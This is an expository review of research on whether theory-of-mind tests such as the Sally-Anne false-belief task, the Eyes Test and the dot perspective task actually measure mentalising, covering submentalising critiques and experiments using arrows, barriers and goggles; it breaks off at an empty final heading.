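# Do theory-of-mind tests measure mentalising? The evidence on false-belief and perspective-taking tasks

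## Theory-of-mind tests and the doubt about them

Psychologists use theory-of-mind tests to find out whether a person represents what someone else sees, knows, wants or believes. In the best-known test, a child watches a doll hide a marble and leave, sees a second doll move the marble, and says where the first doll will look for it when she comes back. Since the 1980s, researchers have given such tests to preschoolers, autistic children, psychiatric patients and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. Other tests, designed for healthy adults, use photographs, short stories or films, or measure how quickly people press a button.

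Mentalising means attributing mental states, such as seeing, knowing, wanting or believing, to oneself or others. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from a person's answers, glances or reaction times. Critics of the tests doubt that inference, because a person might give the same answer, or look at the same place, after thinking only about where an object went and where people were standing.

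### A chimpanzee and a puppet show

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states. They called it a "theory" because mental states are not directly observable and an animal that infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

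Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had understood what the man wanted and had assumed that he knew how to get it. They ruled out the possibility that she had simply matched the objects in the photograph to those on the screen, since every object appeared in every scene. But she might have completed a familiar sequence, having reached and climbed for things in her own cage, or picked what she would have done in the man's place. They conceded that they could not tell from this experiment which explanation was right.

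The same journal printed replies by philosophers. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah should not have reached her prediction "by purely behavioural computations", without thinking about the man's mind. He suggested varying what the man could know about the situation, for example by letting the ape see someone turn a key while the man is not looking, or sneak a box away behind a screen. Daniel Dennett also replied, in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1978). According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast interview with Dennett, a puppet show he saw in 1964 gave him the idea of testing whether someone can keep track of another's false belief. It also persuaded him that such tests should look for spontaneous behaviour, such as laughter, because answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists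 adopted false-belief tests, but for a long time they mostly used verbal questions.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces their abstract. Children aged three to nine followed two stories in which a character put an object in one place and someone moved it while the character was away. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place, the correct answer, in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A child guessing between two places would get both stories right about a quarter of the time, so the youngest children probably weren't guessing and seem to have been drawn to the wrong answer.

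### One Sally-Anne trial

Baron-Cohen (1985), working with Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, used a shorter version with two dolls, and theirs is the one that most people now mean by a false-belief task. A trial goes like this:

1. The experimenter introduces the dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
3. Anne moves the marble to her own box.
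4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket.
5. The experimenter asks two control questions: where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning.

The control questions identify children who did not follow or remember the story. A child who does not know that the marble is now in the box has no false belief to attribute to Sally, because the child thinks Sally is right. A child who has forgotten that the marble was first in the basket cannot work out that Sally will look there. Wimmer and Perner found that when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had misremembered the original location only about 20% of the time, so forgetting did not explain most of their errors.

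The story needs a false belief because a true one would not distinguish a child who tracks what Sally believes from one who only tracks where the marble is. If Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, both children would say that Sally will look in the new location.

| | Sally watches the move | Sally is away during the move |
|---|---|---|
| Where the marble is | box | box |
| Where Sally thinks it is | box | basket |
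| Where Sally last saw it | box | basket |

If Sally watches the marble being moved to the box, a child who thinks about her belief and a child who only reports where the marble is will both say "box". Their answers differ only if Sally is away during the move. The version in which Sally watches, known as a true-belief control, is still worth running alongside the other because it identifies a child who always names the first hiding place.

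The bottom row of the table shows the problem. Sally's false belief differs from where the marble really is, but in both columns her belief matches the place where she last saw it. A child could therefore pass both versions by applying a rule about behaviour: people look for things where they last saw them.

### Asking, watching and seeing

The Sally-Anne task is an explicit test, in which the researcher directly asks the participant what someone thinks, sees, feels or will do. In an implicit test, the researcher asks no such question and infers mentalising from gaze, looking time or response speed. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) describe two kinds of implicit test for young children. In violation-of-expectation tasks, researchers measure whether children look longer when an agent acts inconsistently with its belief. In anticipatory-looking tasks, they record where children look before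 the agent acts. Both are closer to what Dennett had in mind than a direct question is.

Other tests concern seeing instead of believing, and psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. Level-1 perspective-taking is working out whether another person can see something. Level-2 perspective-taking is working out how it looks to them. If two people face each other across a figure drawn on the floor, the one who sees a 6 needs level 1 to know that the other can see the figure, and level 2 to know that the other sees a 9. A person can often answer a level-1 question by checking whether anything blocks the line between someone's eyes and an object. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to attributing a mental state.

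Explicit and implicit tests give results that are hard to reconcile. Children usually begin to pass explicit false-belief tasks at around four, yet infants of 13 to 15 months have appeared to pass implicit ones. Similarly, adults deal with one another fluently, yet direct tests suggest that reasoning about beliefs takes effort. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed that adults have two systems. One appears early, works fast and with little effort, and tracks "belief-like states" within narrow limits. The other develops later, handles far more kinds of belief, and makes heavy demands on attention and memory. Apperly and Butterfill took the model from research on number. Fourteen-month-olds tend to search a box twice after seeing two objects go in and three times after seeing three, but only once after seeing four. Adults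 who have no chance to count are also exact only up to three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call such limits signature limits, and researchers can use them to tell which system is at work. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) later described the fast system as using a "minimal model of mind". On this proposal, an infant might pass an implicit test by tracking something about the agent that resembles a belief but isn't one, so there may be an ability between full mentalising and none at all.

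### Submentalising

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, is more sceptical. In *Submentalizing* (2014), she examined the leading experiments on fast, automatic mentalising in adults and argued that none of them provides evidence for it. She thinks part of the problem is that researchers use "implicit mentalising" in at least three senses. One of her examples is a woman deftly following her dance partner's lead, responding to signals that arrive too quickly for her to think deliberately about what he intends.

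- In the agnostic sense, to call this implicit mentalising is only to describe how it strikes an observer. It looks like mentalising, and deliberation seems unlikely.
- In the contrastive sense, it looks like mentalising and is something else. The woman responds to pressure and movement, say, and represents no intentions.
- In the assertive sense, it is a form of mentalising. The woman does represent her partner's intentions, quickly and automatically.

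Heyes would reserve "implicit mentalising" for the assertive sense. She proposed a new word, "submentalising", for the contrastive sense. It refers to domain-general processes that do not represent mental states but produce behaviour that looks like mentalising in social settings. Domain-general processes, such as attention and memory, work the same way on social and non-social material. Her candidates include involuntary shifts of attention, the coding of locations as left or right, distraction, and retroactive interference, in which a new event disrupts the memory of an earlier one. For example, a picture of a person facing left may shift a viewer's attention to the left just as an arrow would. Experimenters can test this by replacing the person with an arrow and checking whether the results change.

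A broader version of the doubt comes from work on apes and does not depend on any particular process. Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, describes the argument as Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made it. They consider an animal that remembers a large amount of observed behaviour, including what tends to follow what, and can work out what will probably happen next. If it could also reason about mental states, it would still have to notice and classify behaviour before inferring anything about a mind, and in familiar situations the behaviour alone may already be enough for the prediction. Povinelli and Vonk thought this was true of much human social life as well.

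Bennett replied in 1978 that if an ape copes with enough different situations, the purely behavioural inferences become "dauntingly complex", while an explanation based on belief stays simple. He took that difference as the reason to credit the ape with beliefs about beliefs. The reply seems right in principle, but it has been hard to apply. Apperly and Butterfill point out that both sides in the argument over infants claim to have the simpler explanation. A rule like "people look where they last saw it" is very simple, and it can easily explain success on a single test with one marble.

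### What a pass or a failure shows

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring Mindreading* (Turner and Felisberti, 2017) reports that researchers have questioned the construct validity of false-belief tasks, which can overstate or understate a person's ability to mentalise.

A child may fail a false-belief task and still be able to mentalise. Defenders of early competence, as summarised by Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022), argue that to answer the standard question a child must also work out what the questioner means, resist answering with the marble's real location, and remember the story. These demands are hard for three-year-olds, they argue, but are separate from understanding belief. Rebecca Saxe, in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, explains that one could check this with a task that is just as difficult but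 involves nobody's thoughts. Debbie Zaitchik devised one in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. If children who fail the belief question also fail this one, their difficulty may not be with mentalising.

A person may also pass without mentalising. Turner and Felisberti note that some autistic people pass second-order tasks, which concern what one character believes about another's belief, but still have difficulty in everyday social life. These people may be relying on verbal strategies, such as using what they know about the grammar of sentences like "she thinks that the marble is in the basket".

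"This test does not show that she can mentalise" is a much weaker claim than "she cannot mentalise", and people in this debate easily confuse the two. Without further controls, a three-year-old's answer that Sally will look in the box supports little more than the weaker claim. The same distinction applies to sceptical arguments about adults. Heyes accepts that adults mentalise, for example when they answer unhurried questions about what another person believes. She mainly argues that certain fast responses are poor evidence of mentalising. She also suggests that submentalising could get people through many social situations on its own, but that claim about daily life would need evidence beyond the weakness of some experiments.

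### What to call the ability

Loose terminology has made it easier to treat a poor test score as a missing ability. François Quesque, a psychologist at Université Paris Nanterre, told The Transmitter for *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'* that with a theory, "you have it or you don't have it", whereas tests produce a range of scores. He prefers to say that autistic people are less efficient at mentalising rather than that they have no theory of mind.

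Quesque and 44 other researchers spent six years agreeing on a vocabulary for mental state attribution, and 43 of the 45 signed the result. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) defines "mentalising" as the ability to attribute mental states, and 90% of the panel accepted that definition. It defines "theory of mind" more narrowly, as using folk knowledge about how minds work, such as that people differ in what they believe, to think about one's own or someone else's mental states. Theory of mind is therefore one of several ways of mentalising. Eighty per cent of the panel agreed with this definition, though 66% had been using the two terms as strict synonyms. The panel included Baron-Cohen, Frith, Perner, Apperly and Renée Baillargeon, who disagree on many other questions. No definition won unanimous support, and Quesque and colleagues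 acknowledge that their choice of experts may have been biased.

Some researchers still use "theory of mind" and "mentalising" interchangeably, although there is no longer agreement that they mean the same thing. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, treats them as synonyms, and *At the heart of human communication* (2025) defines theory of mind generally as the capacity to attribute mental states. The tests are also still called "theory-of-mind tests", though in practice they measure mentalising, if they measure either.

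### Four questions in one

Whether these tests measure mentalising depends on who takes them and how. Children who pass explicit tests at four or five may understand belief, or they may be following a rule that happens to give the right answer. Those who fail at three may lack the concept of belief, or they may just find the task too hard. For infants and toddlers, who take implicit tests, researchers must establish that the looking patterns are reliable before asking what produces them.

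Healthy adults get nearly everything right on the standard explicit tests, which raises a different difficulty. Researchers therefore use harder material, such as subtle expressions and long stories, but a low score might then reflect a small emotion vocabulary or poor reading. For implicit tests, researchers agree that adults can mentalise but dispute whether they do so automatically, when no one has asked them to and it may even slow them down. Heyes acknowledges that evidence of automatic mentalising in adults would make mentalising in infancy more plausible, because it would show that mentalising can take little mental effort. Evidence against it would not weaken the findings from four-year-olds who can say where Sally will look and why.

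## What each test logically requires

Before giving anyone a theory-of-mind test, researchers can work out what a person would have to do to pass it. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti did this for the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) and concluded that people can pass most of them without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state at all.

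### Two criteria

Quesque and Rossetti proposed two criteria. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024) later applied them to many tests for adults in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*.

- **Mentalising:** people must succeed by understanding or inferring mental states, and not through lower-level processes such as associative learning.
- **Non-merging:** people must represent the other person's mental state and keep it apart from their own.

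The Sally-Anne task meets the non-merging criterion, because a child who assumes that everyone shares his view will name the marble's real location and be wrong. The true-belief control does not meet it, because Sally and the child believe the same thing, so he can answer correctly by reporting his own belief.

Some tests meet the first criterion but not the second. Tsui and colleagues concluded that this is true of tests in which people infer a character's intentions from cartoons. A participant has to think about an intention, but it could be his own, because he can imagine what he would do next and assume that the character will do the same. Sarah the chimpanzee may have chosen her photographs this way.

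People can also merge two views to a greater or lesser degree. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees, 2026) uses a false-belief task for adults that measures this. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Half the participants read that her sister moves it to a red one, and the other half read that her sister comes into the room but not that she moves the violin. In both versions the sister rearranges the containers, and participants estimate the percentage chance that Vicki will look first in each. No particular percentage is correct, but Vicki knows equally little in both versions, so if the first group gives the red container a higher figure, their own knowledge has affected their estimate. Birch and Bloom, who devised the task, found this effect in adults in 2007.

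### Six tests compared

*A Study of Theory of Mind in Paranoid Schizophrenia* gives an example from Strange Stories, a test in which participants explain why a character said or did something. A captured soldier tells his captors where his army's vehicles are, knowing that they will think he is lying. To explain this fully, a participant has to see that the captors will believe something false and that the soldier is counting on it. A correct answer earns two points, and an incomplete or ambiguous one earns one. A participant who says only that soldiers protect their army might get a point for a motive that would fit almost any soldier. The test also includes eight stories about physical events, which help to show whether someone has trouble with stories in general.

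Faux pas stories are about people who hurt someone without meaning to. In one, the winner of a writing contest tells another contestant that winning was easy because the other stories were terrible. The winner doesn't know that the listener also entered. A participant using only the rule that it is rude to call other people's work terrible could recognise that the remark was hurtful, but could not tell a faux pas from a deliberate insult. They could probably answer only some of the eight questions the examiner asks about each story.

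In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants look at photographs of the area around people's eyes and choose which of four words, such as "suspicious", describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Langenbach, Koelkebeck and Knoch (2023), in *Mentalising and depression*, point out that one could recognise an emotion in a face without representing what the person feels or thinks, or why. A participant might just learn which expressions go with which words. The test also has no story, and participants have no conflicting view of their own to set aside.

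In the animated triangles test, participants watch shapes move around a screen and describe what is happening. Examiners give credit for descriptions that mention thoughts, desires or emotions. A participant might describe one triangle's movement as "teasing" because it fits a familiar pattern, without working out what either triangle is meant to believe.

The dot-counting task is an implicit test. Participants see a picture of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls and confirm how many dots they themselves can see. They take longer if the figure would see a different number, an effect known as altercentric interference. Some researchers infer that participants have worked out what the figure sees. Heyes suggests instead that the figure's face and body draw attention to one side, and the participant registers the number of dots there. If that number differs from the total, resolving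 the conflict takes time. The participant has to keep two numbers apart but doesn't need to represent either as anyone's view.

| Test | Mentalising | Non-merging | Whose verdict | Cheapest route without mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief task | Yes | Yes | Quesque and Rossetti | Name the place where the person last saw the object |
| Strange Stories | Yes | Yes | Quesque and Rossetti | Give a stock motive for that kind of character |
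| Faux pas stories | Yes | Yes | Tsui and colleagues | Apply a rule of good manners |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test | No | No | Quesque and Rossetti; Tsui and colleagues agree | Match an expression to a word |
| Animated triangles | No | No | Quesque and Rossetti; Tsui and colleagues agree | Match a pattern of movement to a word |
| Dot-counting task | No | No | An inference from the criteria, not a published rating | Shift attention to the side that the figure faces |

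Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, report Quesque and Rossetti's verdicts on Strange Stories, the Eyes Test and the animations, and their approval of false-belief tasks. Foulds and colleagues also cite Quesque and Rossetti as judging false-belief tasks adequate. Their critique therefore does not extend to the best-known test. A child could pass a false-belief task by following a rule about where people last saw things. Quesque and Rossetti evidently do not count this against the task, though it might fail their first criterion if that were read more strictly.

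Their claim that most classic tests fall short depends on which tests one counts. Tsui and colleagues compiled a list in which 16 tests met both criteria, seven met only the first and five met neither, counting revised and shortened versions separately. They call their ratings preliminary, and their list includes many newer tests, such as ones in which participants watch films of people interacting. But the most widely used test, the Eyes Test, met neither criterion. It appeared in 41 of the 90 studies they reviewed. The Hinting Task, in which people interpret indirect remarks, came second with 23 studies and met both.

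*What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of measures for neuropsychiatric patients, lists four measures mentioned in more than 20% of the papers it covered: a set of photographs of facial emotions, an empathy questionnaire, the Eyes Test and the faux pas test. Only the faux pas test requires people to work out what someone doesn't know.

### Disputed verdicts

Researchers can disagree about what a test requires even when they use the same criteria. Montgomery and colleagues describe a rival view that the animations and Strange Stories share a conceptual core, because in both people explain social behaviour by inferring mental states. They also found, in 207 adults, that scores on the animations grouped with scores on Strange Stories and complex false-belief questions, which one would not expect from Quesque and Rossetti's analysis. But that analysis concerns what people must do to pass, and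 many may do more. Someone who could pass by matching movements to words might still think about what the triangles want.

The same is true of the non-merging criterion. People often attribute beliefs that they share. For example, two friends may both know that a shop is shut, and each may know that the other knows. A test of such shared beliefs would not meet the criterion, because participants could answer from their own knowledge, but this would not show that they had answered that way.

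A test can meet the non-merging criterion without involving a false belief. Phillips and Norby argue in *Factive Theory of Mind* that researchers who insist on false belief confuse one kind of mental content with the more general ability to represent someone else's understanding of the world when it differs from one's own. In the writing contest, for example, the participant knows that the listener entered, but the winner doesn't know this. The participant has to keep this knowledge separate from the winner's ignorance, but need not attribute any definite false belief to the winner.

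### The critics and their targets

Critics of theory-of-mind tests doubt different tests. Quesque and Rossetti mainly doubt tests in which people recognise emotions or other states from what they see, but accept false-belief tasks. Heyes doubts implicit tests but treats a four-year-old's success on the Sally-Anne task as explicit mentalising.

William Fabricius doubts the very task that the others accept. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (2021), argue that most children do not understand beliefs, whether false or true, until middle childhood. They think younger children use perceptual access reasoning, the rule that people who see are right and people who do not see are wrong. A child who uses it could pass the Sally-Anne task in three steps:

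1. Sally comes back and cannot see the marble, so she does not know where it is.
2. People who do not know get things wrong.
3. The marble is in the box, so the wrong place is the basket.

Suppose a child reasons that Sally will look in the wrong place because she cannot see the marble. The child gives the correct answer on the false-belief task without any idea that Sally still has a belief from before she left. The same rule leads to a wrong answer when her belief is true. If Sally watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, goes out and comes back, she cannot see it when she returns, so the child says "basket".

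A child who reasons like this may still meet both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, because seeing and knowing are mental states and the child distinguishes what he knows from what Sally doesn't know. Fabricius and colleagues use a harder standard, asking whether children understand belief in particular. A five-year-old who says "basket" could therefore be mentalising by Quesque and Rossetti's criteria without understanding belief.

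Heyes also disagrees with the neuroscientist Chris Frith, her co-author on a 2014 paper arguing that children learn to read minds from other people, much as they learn to read words. Brent Strickland and Pierre Jacob replied to that paper in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* (2015). In comments on their reply, Frith argued that implicit mentalising is genuine but depends on different mechanisms from the explicit kind. Strickland and Jacob think that one system handles both kinds. They accuse Heyes and Frith of confusing measures with abilities, since researchers can use both direct questions and looking times to study a single ability.

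Strickland and Jacob are right that a test's format does not establish which ability produces the response. Heyes replied in a comment that she had argued for submentalising rather than assuming it, and had reviewed the evidence from adults, infants and animals separately. Her case therefore depends on whether the specific processes she proposes can explain the specific results.

### What a cheaper route proves

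A critic who finds a cheaper route to a correct answer has shown that people could have taken it. It does not follow that they did. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis, makes the difference clear. Let R be the response that researchers observe, M the hypothesis that mentalising produced it, and S the hypothesis that submentalising did. Then:

P(M | R) / P(S | R) = [P(R | M) / P(R | S)] × [P(M) / P(S)]

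The left-hand side is the odds of mentalising against submentalising after seeing the response, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. If both processes would produce the response equally reliably, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, so the response is not evidence for or against mentalising. Someone who thought mentalising three times as likely before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

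To get evidence that favours one hypothesis over the other, researchers need a condition in which they would expect a different response under each. One option is an inanimate control, such as an arrow in place of the figure. If the response depends on a domain-general process, it should still occur with the arrow, as long as the arrow draws attention as well as the figure does.

Replacing the person with an arrow does not rule out every alternative to mentalising. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* separates submentalising from "smart behaviour reading", in which people predict actions from what they know about behaviour. Submentalising processes work on objects as well as people, whereas a rule about where people look for things applies only to people. An effect that disappears with the arrow would therefore count against submentalising, but it might still come from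 following a behaviour rule.

Parsimony affects how likely each explanation is before the results are considered, and both sides can claim it. Heyes relies on processes that psychologists already know from experiments with no social content, so she does not have to assume that adults also have a fast mentalising system. But she needs a different process for each of the five leading experiments on adults: shifts of attention for dot-counting, spatial coding of one's own responses when two people share a task, spatial coding around an object for moving triangles, retroactive interference for films about a hidden ball, and distraction for a test of where people look. A single ability to mentalise automatically would cover all five. Five familiar processes require fewer new assumptions than five invented ones, but each of Heyes's explanations still has to fit the experiment for which she proposes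 it.

### Jacob's objections

The philosopher Jacob checked two of those explanations against the details of the experiments in *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* (2017), an essay for the website Cognition and Culture. He began with Heyes's account of a 2005 study by Onishi and Baillargeon, in which 15-month-olds repeatedly saw a woman reach into a green box that held a toy. In one condition, the toy moved to a yellow box while she was away. The infants looked longer when she later reached for the yellow box than when she reached for the green one, as if they expected her to act on a false belief.

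Heyes proposes that the infants registered only colours, shapes and movements, so a reach towards yellow was newer to them than a reach towards green. They had just seen the toy move towards yellow, which should have made yellow less new, but Heyes suggests that the woman's sudden return interfered with their memory of it. Jacob thinks these two proposals conflict. He argues that the woman's return could have this effect only if the infants recognised her as an agent, which the first proposal does not allow for.

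This objection seems to overstate what distraction requires. A large shape that appears suddenly can grab an infant's attention whether or not the infant recognises it as an agent. Heyes (2014) similarly argues that, for adults, a pile of boxes appearing on a screen could interfere with memory just as a character could.

Jacob's second objection is stronger because it uses Heyes's explanation to predict a result that she had not set out to explain. In an experiment by Kovács, Téglás and Endress, adults watched films of a ball and a Smurf, a small blue cartoon character, and pressed a button if they saw the ball when a screen fell. When the ball had left while the Smurf was away but turned out to be there after all, adults detected it faster than when the Smurf had seen it leave. Heyes suggests that the Smurf's return made them less sure that the ball had gone. If so, his return should also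 make them less sure that the ball is there when it has come back during his absence, and they should detect it more slowly than when he saw it come back. Jacob points out that they did not.

That result counts against Heyes's explanation of this experiment, but it doesn't establish that the adults were tracking the Smurf's belief. Jacob himself notes that Phillips and colleagues (2015) had criticised the mentalising interpretation on other grounds. Other non-mentalising explanations remain possible when one is refuted, and mentalising itself remains possible even when one of them fits the results.

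In a comment on Jacob's essay, John Michael derived a further prediction for the infant study. In another condition, the toy moves back from the yellow box to the green one while the woman is away. If her return makes infants forget this last move, they should think the toy is in the yellow box and be surprised to see it come out of the green one. Michael suggested testing this by splicing the existing videos. As of January 2018, nobody had done so, and he and Jacob said they would bet against Heyes's prediction.

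The mentalising account may also be hard to test, as the debate over arrows shows. Heyes and her colleagues found that an arrow could slow people's dot-counting about as much as a human figure did. Jacob suggests in a footnote that this may not help the sceptics, because people may be "super-mentalizers" who find it hard not to interpret their surroundings in terms of minds. They might take an arrow as another person's signal, meant to draw their attention to a dot.

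Heyes had already answered a closely related defence in 2014. She argued that if researchers allow that participants might represent what an arrow "sees", no inanimate control could count against implicit mentalising, and researchers would find it "everywhere and therefore nowhere". Researchers using an implicit test can't ask participants whether they were thinking about the arrow as if it had a mind, as they could in an explicit test, so they have to specify in advance when mentalising should occur.

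In his version, Jacob attributes the mental state to whoever made the arrow, not to the arrow itself. This is more plausible, because people do use arrows to communicate, but it has the same weakness unless it leads to a prediction that could fail. According to Heyes, the mentalising defence would be more credible if arrows slowed people only when the experimenter mixed them with human figures, so that participants confused the two, and not when the arrows appeared in a block of their own.

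## Dot-counting experiments on automatic perspective-taking

Much of the argument over automatic mentalising in adults concerns the dot-counting task, or dot perspective task. Samson, Apperly and colleagues introduced it in *Seeing it their way* (2010) to find out whether adults work out what someone else can see even when they have no reason to. It tests level-1 perspective-taking, because all that matters is whether the person in the picture can see a dot.

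### A trial with two dots

The person in the picture is an avatar, a computer-generated man or woman who stands in the middle of a room and faces the left or the right wall. There are up to three red dots on the walls. A trial goes like this:

1. A cross appears on the screen, followed by the word "you", which tells participants to judge what they themselves can see. On other trials the word is "he" or "she", and they judge what the avatar can see.
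2. A digit appears for three-quarters of a second. Suppose it is a 2.
3. The picture of the room appears.
4. Participants press one button if the number of dots matches the digit and another if it does not. They have two seconds.

Suppose the avatar faces left. If both dots are on the left wall, the participant and the avatar both see two dots, and the trial is consistent. If each wall has one dot, the participant sees two but the avatar sees only one, and the trial is inconsistent. When the word is "you", the correct answer is "yes" in both cases, and the participant could ignore the avatar.

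When the 16 students in the first experiment judged their own view, they took 643 milliseconds (ms) on consistent trials and 691 ms on inconsistent ones. This 48 ms slowing is the altercentric interference that the debate is about. Interference in the opposite direction was larger. When the students judged the avatar's view, they were 107 ms slower if they themselves could see a different number. These figures come only from trials on which the right answer was "yes". Consistent "no" trials are unusually easy because the digit matches nobody's view.

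In that experiment, "you" trials and "he" or "she" trials were mixed together. Samson and colleagues then put them in separate blocks and told 16 new participants before each block whose view to judge. The slowing on own-view trials was still 37 ms. In a third experiment, participants judged only their own view throughout, and a rectangle replaced the avatar on some trials. Only the avatar slowed them. Samson and colleagues concluded that adults compute what other people see rapidly and involuntarily.

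### Two causal chains

Take the inconsistent trial with one dot on each wall. If mentalising causes the delay, it does so like this:

1. The participant sees that the avatar is facing left.
2. The participant works out, without meaning to, that the avatar can see one dot.
3. That "one" conflicts with the two dots that the participant can see.
4. Resolving the conflict delays the answer.

Heyes and her colleagues think that a shift of attention causes it instead:

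1. The avatar's forehead, eyes and nose draw the participant's attention to the left.
2. The participant registers that there is one dot on the left.
3. That "one" conflicts with the total of two.
4. Resolving the conflict delays the answer.

The two explanations differ only over whether the number one stands for what somebody sees, as in the mentalising chain, or for how many dots are on one side of a picture, as in the attention chain. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalising*, describe a version of the attention explanation that does not need two conflicting numbers. On a consistent trial, the avatar directs attention to where all the dots are, which helps the participant. On an inconsistent trial, some dots are behind the avatar, so the participant has to look back for them. Eye-tracking results fit this explanation, since people's eyes stop at more places on inconsistent trials.

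### Arrows in place of avatars

An arrow directs attention but sees nothing, so it makes a good inanimate control. In *Avatars and Arrows* (2014), Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues matched arrows to the avatars in height, area and colouring, and tested 28 adults in separate blocks of trials with each. On own-view trials the avatar slowed people by 62 ms and the arrow by 58 ms. The arrow slowed people just as much in the half of the group who saw it before any avatar.

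Eighteen other adults took part in a repeat of Samson's third experiment, with an arrow in place of the rectangle. They judged only their own view and were told to ignore whatever was in the middle of the room. The avatar slowed them by 35 ms and the arrow by 33 ms. Santiesteban and colleagues think the rectangle had no effect because it did not point anywhere. Its two edges were different colours, green and purple, but neither was a front.

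The participants who saw the arrow first had no human figures to confuse it with, so their results count against the defence that people treat arrows as if they could see. But on some trials they had to say how many dots the arrow was pointing at, which gave them a reason to attend to its direction. The 18 adults in the other experiment never had to do this, but they saw arrows and avatars mixed together, so neither experiment removed both problems.

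Some researchers also doubt that arrows are free of mental associations. *Altercentric interference in level 1 visual perspective taking* (Furlanetto, Becchio and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds judged which chocolate a cartoon character wanted. When an arrow pointed to one chocolate and the character looked at another, the children were more likely to go by the arrow. Arrows are therefore poor examples of things unconnected to minds. But Gardner and Thorn describe a later experiment in which an electric desk fan produced the same kind of interference, and it is hard to believe that people attribute a view of the room to a fan.

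In *Do humans spontaneously take the perspective of others?* (2016), Cole, Atkinson and colleagues raised the larger problem that perspective-taking and attention shifts could operate independently and still produce similar results, so the arrow's effect does not show what causes the avatar's. They argued for a different control, in which the avatar still faces the dots but cannot see them.

### Barriers

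Cole and colleagues put a barrier with a window on each side of the avatar. The windows were open in some blocks, so the avatar could see the walls, and closed in others. If people are slow because they compute what the avatar sees, closing the windows should eliminate the difference between the two kinds of trial, because the avatar then never sees any dots.

Cole and colleagues tested 24 people and excluded three who made many mistakes. Participants judged only their own view. They were about 40 ms slower when the avatar faced a different number of dots from the number they saw, and closing the windows made no detectable difference. The experimenters had told them before each block whether the avatar could see. Five other people, asked directly how many dots the avatar could see, got every answer right, so the pictures were not confusing.

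Baker, Levin and Saylor also used barriers in 2016 and got the opposite result. According to Gardner and Thorn, interference in the 2016 experiments occurred only when the avatar could see the dots. The barrier's effect may have been fairly small. Gardner and Thorn put the key effect in one of these experiments at 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 (partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for). An effect of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 21. Gardner and Thorn count Langton's *I Don't See It Your Way* (2018) among the studies in which barriers made no difference.

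Even a clear positive result with barriers could be explained without mentalising. People learn from years of experience that others do not react to things behind walls and doors. A participant could apply this rule about behaviour and treat the dots behind a barrier as irrelevant to the avatar, without representing what the avatar sees. Negative results do not have this weakness, because they count against both the behaviour rule and mentalising.

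### The goggles test

Heyes proposed the goggles test in the 1990s in her work on other primates, and researchers have since adapted it for infants and adults. The participant tries on two pairs of goggles, say a red pair and an orange pair. One pair is transparent and the other is opaque, but from the outside they differ only in colour. The participant then sees someone else wearing one of the pairs.

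The wearer's appearance doesn't show whether they can see. The participant has also never watched how people behave in red or orange goggles, so they can't have learned a rule about it. They have to infer from their own experience that, because they couldn't see through the red goggles, the wearer can't either. In the dot perspective task, the avatar's body also points the same way whichever goggles it wears, so its effect on the participant's attention should stay the same.

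| What the avatar wears | Own-view slowing if people compute what it sees | Own-view slowing if it only shifts attention |
|---|---|---|
| No goggles | Yes | Yes |
| Goggles the participant knows to be transparent | Yes | Yes |
| Goggles the participant knows to be opaque | No | Yes |

The "no" in the table means that the difference between consistent and inconsistent trials should disappear when the goggles are opaque. People might still answer slowly on both kinds of trial. An avatar in opaque goggles sees no dots, so its view conflicts with the participant's on every trial that has dots.

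Furlanetto and colleagues ran this test with 18 students, one of whom they excluded for answering very slowly. The goggles had mirrored lenses that hid the wearer's eyes. Each student wore both pairs for a minute, and the experimenters told them which pair the avatar could see through. When the avatar wore transparent goggles, students took 625 ms to answer about their own view on consistent trials and 671 ms on inconsistent ones, a difference of 46 ms. Without goggles the difference was 42 ms. With opaque goggles there was no reliable difference. These results match the table's mentalising column, and the researchers concluded that the interference comes from attributing sight to the avatar.

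### The carry-over problem

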